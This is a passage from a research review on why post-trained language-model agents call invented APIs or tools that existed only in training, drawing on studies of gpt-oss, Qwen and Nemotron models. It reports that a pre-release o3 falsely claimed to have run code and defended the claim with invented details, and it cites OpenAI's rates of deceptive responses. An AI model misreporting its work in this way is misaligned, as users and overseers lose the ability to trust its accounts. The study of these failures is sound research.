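Yin and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training, using a similarity score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on prompts about tools. They suggest that training on reasoning disturbs the parts of the model that deal with tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which builds on their findings, goes further, calling this collapse the mechanism.

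A second analysis in the original paper makes that hard to accept. In the model trained on SynTool, similarity fell to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers, on both mathematics problems and tool tasks. This model made up tool use in 90% of cases, yet its internal patterns had changed less than those of the mathematics model, and the change was not specific to tools. The two analyses used different tool prompts, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Yin and colleagues say that their analysis is not a complete causal account.

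### Can preference training undo it?

DPO lowered the rate of made-up tool use from 90.2% to 55.8%, but reward on ordinary tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of roughly half the gain from reinforcement learning. This happened even though the training pairs were designed to prevent it, with a preferred answer that admitted when the right tool was missing and called the tool when it was present. Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off as fundamental, but one preference-training run and one sentence added to a prompt are limited evidence for that claim. They list better-designed rewards among the remedies they did not test.

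In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the model switch to other tools or ask the user, in addition to calling a tool or refusing. They took tasks from an existing collection and either replaced the tools with irrelevant ones or removed a detail that a call would need. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model which of the two new actions fitted each case. DPO then taught it to rank a correct call first, either new action second and a made-up call last. They report that this significantly reduced tool hallucinations and made the model more reliable on its tasks.

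Their definition of tool hallucination includes wrong parameter names and pointless repeated calls, so their results can't be compared with the rates above. Their design lets an agent look for another tool, which SynTool did not, so the agent can earn its reward without guessing. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be searching the documentation.

### Following one model through its checkpoints

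Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model in two stages, with 75,000 examples and then 110,000, and tested a series of 12 checkpoints. The series shows changes that a single before-and-after comparison can miss.

Performance improved on one benchmark and declined on another. On Stack Overflow questions about seven data science libraries, the success rate stayed between 9% and 16% throughout the first stage, then rose to 33% at the first checkpoint of the second stage. On BigCodeBench, which requires calls to many Python libraries, the success rate for completing code fell from 40% in the base model to 28% at the end of training. The official instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 47% on that benchmark, so the decline came from this particular training rather than from instruction tuning in general.

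Scores also swung between checkpoints. On one gap-filling benchmark, three successive checkpoints in the second stage scored 50%, 37% and 48%. Comparing the base model with the middle checkpoint would have shown a drop of more than 10 points, while comparing it with either of the other two would have shown a slight gain. A comparison of invented APIs would therefore need several checkpoints from each stage.

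The series covers only supervised fine-tuning and measures success, not invented APIs. Researchers could extend it using fully open models such as OLMo, whose developers have published the pretraining data and, for several versions, the weights from before and after each main stage of post-training. Researchers could give each checkpoint the CloudAPIBench tasks, with the starter code placed in the model's own answer, and count the calls to methods that do not exist. They could then repeat the test with a documentation tool available and record how often the model used it.

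If the model gave wrong API names from memory at the same rate at every checkpoint but looked names up less often, post-training would have changed its habits and not its knowledge. If lookups became rarer during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning examples would be the more likely cause. If lookups became rarer only afterwards, researchers would still have to find out whether the reinforcement learning environment had accepted invalid calls or had never included a task that required a search.

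### What developers report

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 on questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. In the same month, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to do so. When users challenged it, it sometimes defended the claim by inventing details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly done the work. OpenAI's reasoning models did this more often than its GPT models. Yin and colleagues cite both reports as a reason for their study.

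OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that earlier reasoning models made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, for instance by switching tools off or making them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses to be deceptive, compared with 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning.

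The fall in deceptive responses from o3 to GPT-5 fits the idea that models keep guessing when their training never rewards admitting failure. It is weak evidence, because the two models differed in many other ways and deceptive responses include much more than made-up tool use. A developer could test the idea more directly by training two copies of one checkpoint, one with the impossible tasks and one without, and publishing how often each called functions that do not exist.

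## Calls to tools that existed only in training

When a model calls a tool that is missing from its prompt, the tool's name can sometimes show which stage of training the call came from. A training-only tool is one that a model used in post-training but doesn't have in deployment. If the tool's name and arguments never appeared in public text before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have learned them in pretraining, so a later call to the tool must come from post-training, unless the name is obvious enough for the model to guess.

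This kind of tracing rarely works for invented APIs, because a name like `get_latest_upgrade_details` follows conventions that a model could have learned at any stage. Calls to training-only tools have a different drawback. They are unavailable tool calls rather than invented APIs, because the tools were real during training, and the calls may have been correct in the environment where the model learned them.

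### Mavrin's study of gpt-oss

The most detailed example concerns gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, but it solved 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a different harness. To explain the gap, *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined the published logs and found that the model had called `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool, 860 times, although the harness did not define that tool. When Mavrin added a working version from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this type of failure disappeared.

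Mavrin then searched for other tools that the model might call without being given them. In the first test, Mavrin gave the model 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs and defined no tools. The model called `container.exec` in 4.8% of cases, `repo_browser.print_tree` in 3.4% and `repo_browser.apply_patch` in 1.2%. Mavrin does not report removing tool names from the passages, so the model may have copied some of these names from its prompt. But when Mavrin asked it to explore a project, again with no tools defined, it called `print_tree` 29.4% of the time.

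The prompt format could have encouraged some of these calls. The default template for gpt-oss lists the output channel for tool calls as valid even when a request has no tools, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*. Mavrin built a separate harness and does not specify which channels it listed in prompts without tools. Listing the tool-call channel might explain why the model called a tool, but not why it chose `repo_browser.print_tree`.

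### Separating remembered tools from made-up ones

Mavrin also asked the model 160 times to list the tools whose names begin with `repo_browser`. Its answers contained more than 170 different names, most of which each appeared in under 2% of answers. Mavrin compared these names with the calls the model had made in 1,201 samples with no tools defined.

| Tool | Answers that mentioned it | Actual calls | Mavrin's verdict |
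|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Confirmed |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Confirmed |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Confirmed |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Confirmed |
| `list_files` | 10.6% | 2 | Probably another name for `print_tree` |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Made up |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Made up |

The comparison works because only one of the tests asks the model for names. When asked to list tools, the model has to name some, and any plausible file operation will do, much as a question about a fictitious package invites a made-up answer. In the other samples, the model was trying to do a job, so it was more likely to use a name it had practised than one it had just made up. The two measures can differ sharply. The model almost never listed `apply_patch`, but called it more often than `open_file`,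 the name it listed most.

The arguments in the model's calls are better evidence of memory than the tool names. When Mavrin asked the model to call `print_tree`, it supplied a `path` in all 108 calls and a `depth` in 99% of them. Invented arguments would probably have varied more. When the model described the tools in words, it added between 3 and 10 plausible parameters to each, such as `encoding` and `case_sensitive`, that it never used in a call. The model had therefore learned some details of these tools and made up others, and a reader could not have told them apart from its descriptions alone.

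Some of the verdicts are based on very few calls. If the model called `delete_file` as often as `open_file`, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no `delete_file` calls in 1,201 samples. Mavrin's targeted prompts were also about exploring, searching, reading and patching code, tasks that rarely require deleting a file. `delete_file` could be a real training tool that the model had no reason to use in these tests.

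When Mavrin defined the tools, calls to `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6% on prompts about exploring a project. Calls to `search` rose from 3.8% to 58.8% on search prompts, and calls to `open_file` rose from 1.2% to 21.2% on prompts about reading code. The variants `list_files`, `read_file` and `find` disappeared. However, the model used the tools reliably only when Mavrin defined them in the system message, not in the developer message that OpenAI's guide recommends. The habit seems to depend on details of the prompt format as well as on the tools.

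With these tools and a harness that used OpenAI's own message format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so we can't tell how much the missing tools alone had lowered performance.

### Could pretraining have supplied the names?

Mavrin inferred the training tools from the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three kinds of tool that the models learned to use in post-training: a web browser, a Python environment and developer-defined functions. For coding tests, OpenAI also gave the models a terminal tool with an `exec` function, similar to the one in Codex CLI. The terminal tool is consistent with `container.exec`, but neither description includes `repo_browser`.

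The dates favour post-training as the source of `apply_patch`. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the models' knowledge cutoff and released Codex CLI in April 2025, so pretraining should not have included Codex's version of the tool. The Codex code also links `container.exec` to OpenAI. Bolin's note on a change to that code, *feat: add support for OpenAI tool type, local_shell*, describes sending shell commands through an existing function called `handle_container_exec_with_params`. OpenAI presumably used such names internally before it published them.

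The names alone are weaker evidence than the dates suggest, because programmers had used some of them for years. The Python library `jsonpatch` has a function called `apply_patch`, and the JavaScript library `dockerode` has a method called `container.exec`. A model could have learned either name in pretraining. Pretraining on such code less easily explains why a model would call `apply_patch` as a tool nearly every time it edits a file.

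`repo_browser.print_tree` is more distinctive, and Mavrin was not the only person to see it. In the discussion *ollama and oss-gpt-20b can't call tools*, a user of the coding assistant Continue reports that gpt-oss-20b tried to use `repo_browser.print_tree` when asked to analyse a project, so a quirk of Mavrin's prompts is an unlikely explanation. The next check would be to search public code from before June 2024 for the full name and its arguments, but Mavrin does not report doing so. Comparing gpt-oss with its base model would be even better, but OpenAI did not release the base model.

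Other reports of stray calls are harder to interpret. In *Tool calling errors on both gpt oss models*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Groq, a user removed a tool called `list` from an agent and found that gpt-oss still called it. A reply suggested that caching might be responsible if the tool was the user's own, and a quick attempt to reproduce the problem failed. The user also saw calls to `tavily_search`, but this is a public tool for a commercial search service, so the pretraining data could have included it.

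A retired tool at OpenAI may have caused a similar problem. In *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*, a developer reports that OpenAI's Assistants API occasionally returned calls to `browser`, a tool not listed in its documentation. Someone replying in the thread attributes the calls to training on old ChatGPT conversations and quotes an instruction from ChatGPT's prompt that begins "Do not attempt to use the old `browser` tool". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI was trying to suppress calls to a tool it had withdrawn. The link to training is the replier's guess, and another possible explanation is that OpenAI was introducing a new feature on its servers.

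### Taking away a model's file tools

Removing tools from a working harness gives a more systematic test. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models either eight tools, including `read_file`, `edit_file`, `grep_text` and a bash command line, or bash alone. Bash can do most of the same jobs, but the model has to write the commands itself. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

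| Model | SWE-bench Verified, eight tools / bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight tools / bash only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 10.2% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 42.4% | 28.1% / 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 69.4% | 44.9% / 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% / 45.4% | 37.1% / 43.8% |

The smallest model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on call patterns from its training instead of translating the same actions into bash.

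The model's prompt described the tools it had, so not knowing about them can't easily explain this behaviour. But the study does not show which stage of training was responsible. By 2025, when Nvidia introduced the Nemotron-3 models, public code contained many agent harnesses with tools called `read_file` or something similar, so pretraining could also have taught the pattern. Not every model reacts this way, either. The 550-billion-parameter model did better with bash alone, perhaps because it followed its tool list more closely or because it was better at writing shell commands.

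### Fine-tuning with tools that were made for one study

Pretraining is much easier to rule out in *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), because the tools did not exist when the developer trained the model. The researchers were trying to teach Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to work without a specialised harness. In one set of tasks, the model had to work out which molecules would react to make a given product. An automated process wrote three tools for these tasks: `propose_retrosynthesis`, `smiles_check` and `verify_answer`.

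Ye and colleagues collected worked solutions to 500 tasks in several ways. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each collection, then tested each copy on 100 new tasks with bash as the only tool.

| Source of the worked solutions | Success when collecting them | Success after fine-tuning, bash only |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with bash | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
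| Qwen3.5-9B with the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with bash, corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.4% | 30% |

The copy that scored 3% repeatedly tried to call the harness's tools, which were no longer available, and often ran out of turns. It had learned from more successful solutions than the copy in the row above, but those solutions depended on tools it would not have in the final test. In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol used the specialised harness as guidance but wrote every correction as a bash command, so the model being trained practised only with tools available in the final test.

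This comparison isolates the cause better than the gpt-oss study does. All the copies started from the same model and used the same tasks and training method, so apart from random variation, the fall from 12% to 3% must come from the different solutions. With 100 test tasks, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. Ye and colleagues do not give the number of calls to missing tools, so copies with the same success rate could have made such calls at different rates. The copy trained on Qwen3.5-9B's own solutions with the harness may have stayed at 12% because it rarely tried the missing tools or because it recovered after trying them.

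Ye and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so no lenient environment rewarded the model for a bad call or returned a false success message. Training on 500 examples, each seen twice, was enough to make the model keep calling tools after they were removed. A call to a training-only tool therefore points to post-training, but not specifically to reinforcement learning or a lenient environment.

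### Renaming tools after reinforcement learning

A similar problem can follow reinforcement learning. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs, with 13 tools such as `Go`, `Take` and `Heat`. After training, they merged the tools into five with new names and described the new tools in the prompt. Moving to a drawer, for example, now required calling `ReceptacleControl` with the action `navigate_to`.

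They also varied how much help the model received, but kept the level the same in training and in the final test. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

| Help in the prompt | Success, original tools | Success, merged tools | Invalid calls, merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 81.0% | 33.2% | 81.2% |
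| The same, plus a list of usable tools at each step | 83.0% | 37.8% | 75.1% |
| Full descriptions, the list and the object being carried | 86.9% | 69.6% | 4.3% |

In the examples of invalid calls that Kim and colleagues print, the models wrote `GoTo`, `GoToLocation`, `GoToDiningTable` and `goto_dresser` instead of the old name, `Go`. None of these four was a tool in training or in the test. One model turned the action `navigate_to` into a tool name. It seems to have kept the pattern of giving each movement its own short command, but made up the command. This is closer to an invented API than anything in the gpt-oss study, although the prompt contained the right names.

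Even here, some of the names may have come from pretraining. ALFWorld builds on ALFRED, a public dataset with an action called `GotoLocation`, which is almost identical to the name of one of the invented tools.

The training environment returned an error for each invalid call and deducted 0.1 from a reward of 10 for success, so a successful attempt with five invalid calls could still earn 9.5. A penalty this small might not have stopped the model from making some invalid calls. But the calls it made most often were valid in training, so even a much larger penalty would not have discouraged them.

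After ordinary GRPO with one-line descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 2.7% of tasks with the merged tools, down from 13.5% before training. Training had made it less able to adapt to a new interface. Kim and colleagues do not give the untrained model's rate of invalid calls, so we can't tell how many of the bad calls training had added. Full descriptions did not always help most. After GRPO, the model trained with one-line descriptions and the list of usable tools scored 63.6% with the merged tools, compared with 53.0% for the one with full descriptions.

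The researchers also took the GRPO model trained with one-line descriptions and gave it the full descriptions and other help only in the final test, which used the original tools. Its success rate hardly changed, from 55.6% to 55.4%, while a model that had received the same help throughout training reached 77.9%. A model that has learned to work without certain information may not start using it when it becomes available. If this also applies to code, an agent that practised writing API calls from memory might ignore a documentation tool that its users add later.

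### Planting a fictional tool

Calls to tools that existed only in training show that a model can keep habits from post-training after they stop being useful. They are not evidence that false success messages teach a model to invent APIs, because `apply_patch` presumably worked when gpt-oss trained with it, and even an environment that rejected invalid calls would have rewarded its use. Developers could reduce these errors by providing the same tools in deployment or by varying the tools in training. Making invalid calls fail in training would not be enough if these calls were valid there.

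The same process could occasionally produce what looks like an invented API. Suppose a company trains its agent in containers that have a private package installed. The agent may later import that package on a user's computer, and someone who checked a public registry would count it as invented. Such names should recur in only one company's models, with consistent functions and arguments. Package names shared across companies' models suggest a common source in public text instead.

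Training a model with an invented tool would remove most of the doubt about where later calls to that tool came from. Researchers could make up two tools with arbitrary names and unusual arguments, train one copy of a model with the first tool and another copy with the second, and then test both copies with neither tool available. If the first copy called the first tool in 6% of tasks and the second copy never did, the calls must have come from training, because both copies would have been equally able to guess the name. Researchers could also vary the number of training tasks to measure how much exposure the habit needs, and repeat the test after further training to measure how long it lasts.

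Ye and colleagues came close to this design with supervised fine-tuning, but did not publish counts of the calls to their missing tools. Kim and colleagues came close with reinforcement learning, but used familiar verbs that a model could easily guess.

Researchers could also use a planted tool to test leniency directly. They would train one agent in a strict environment and another in a lenient one, removing the tool from the prompt in half of the training tasks. Both agents would practise with the tool when it was available, so any difference in later calls to it would come from how the environment had handled such calls when the tool was missing. Testing both agents on unfamiliar real libraries would then show whether leniency had only preserved the habit of calling this tool or had also taught the model to guess APIs in general.
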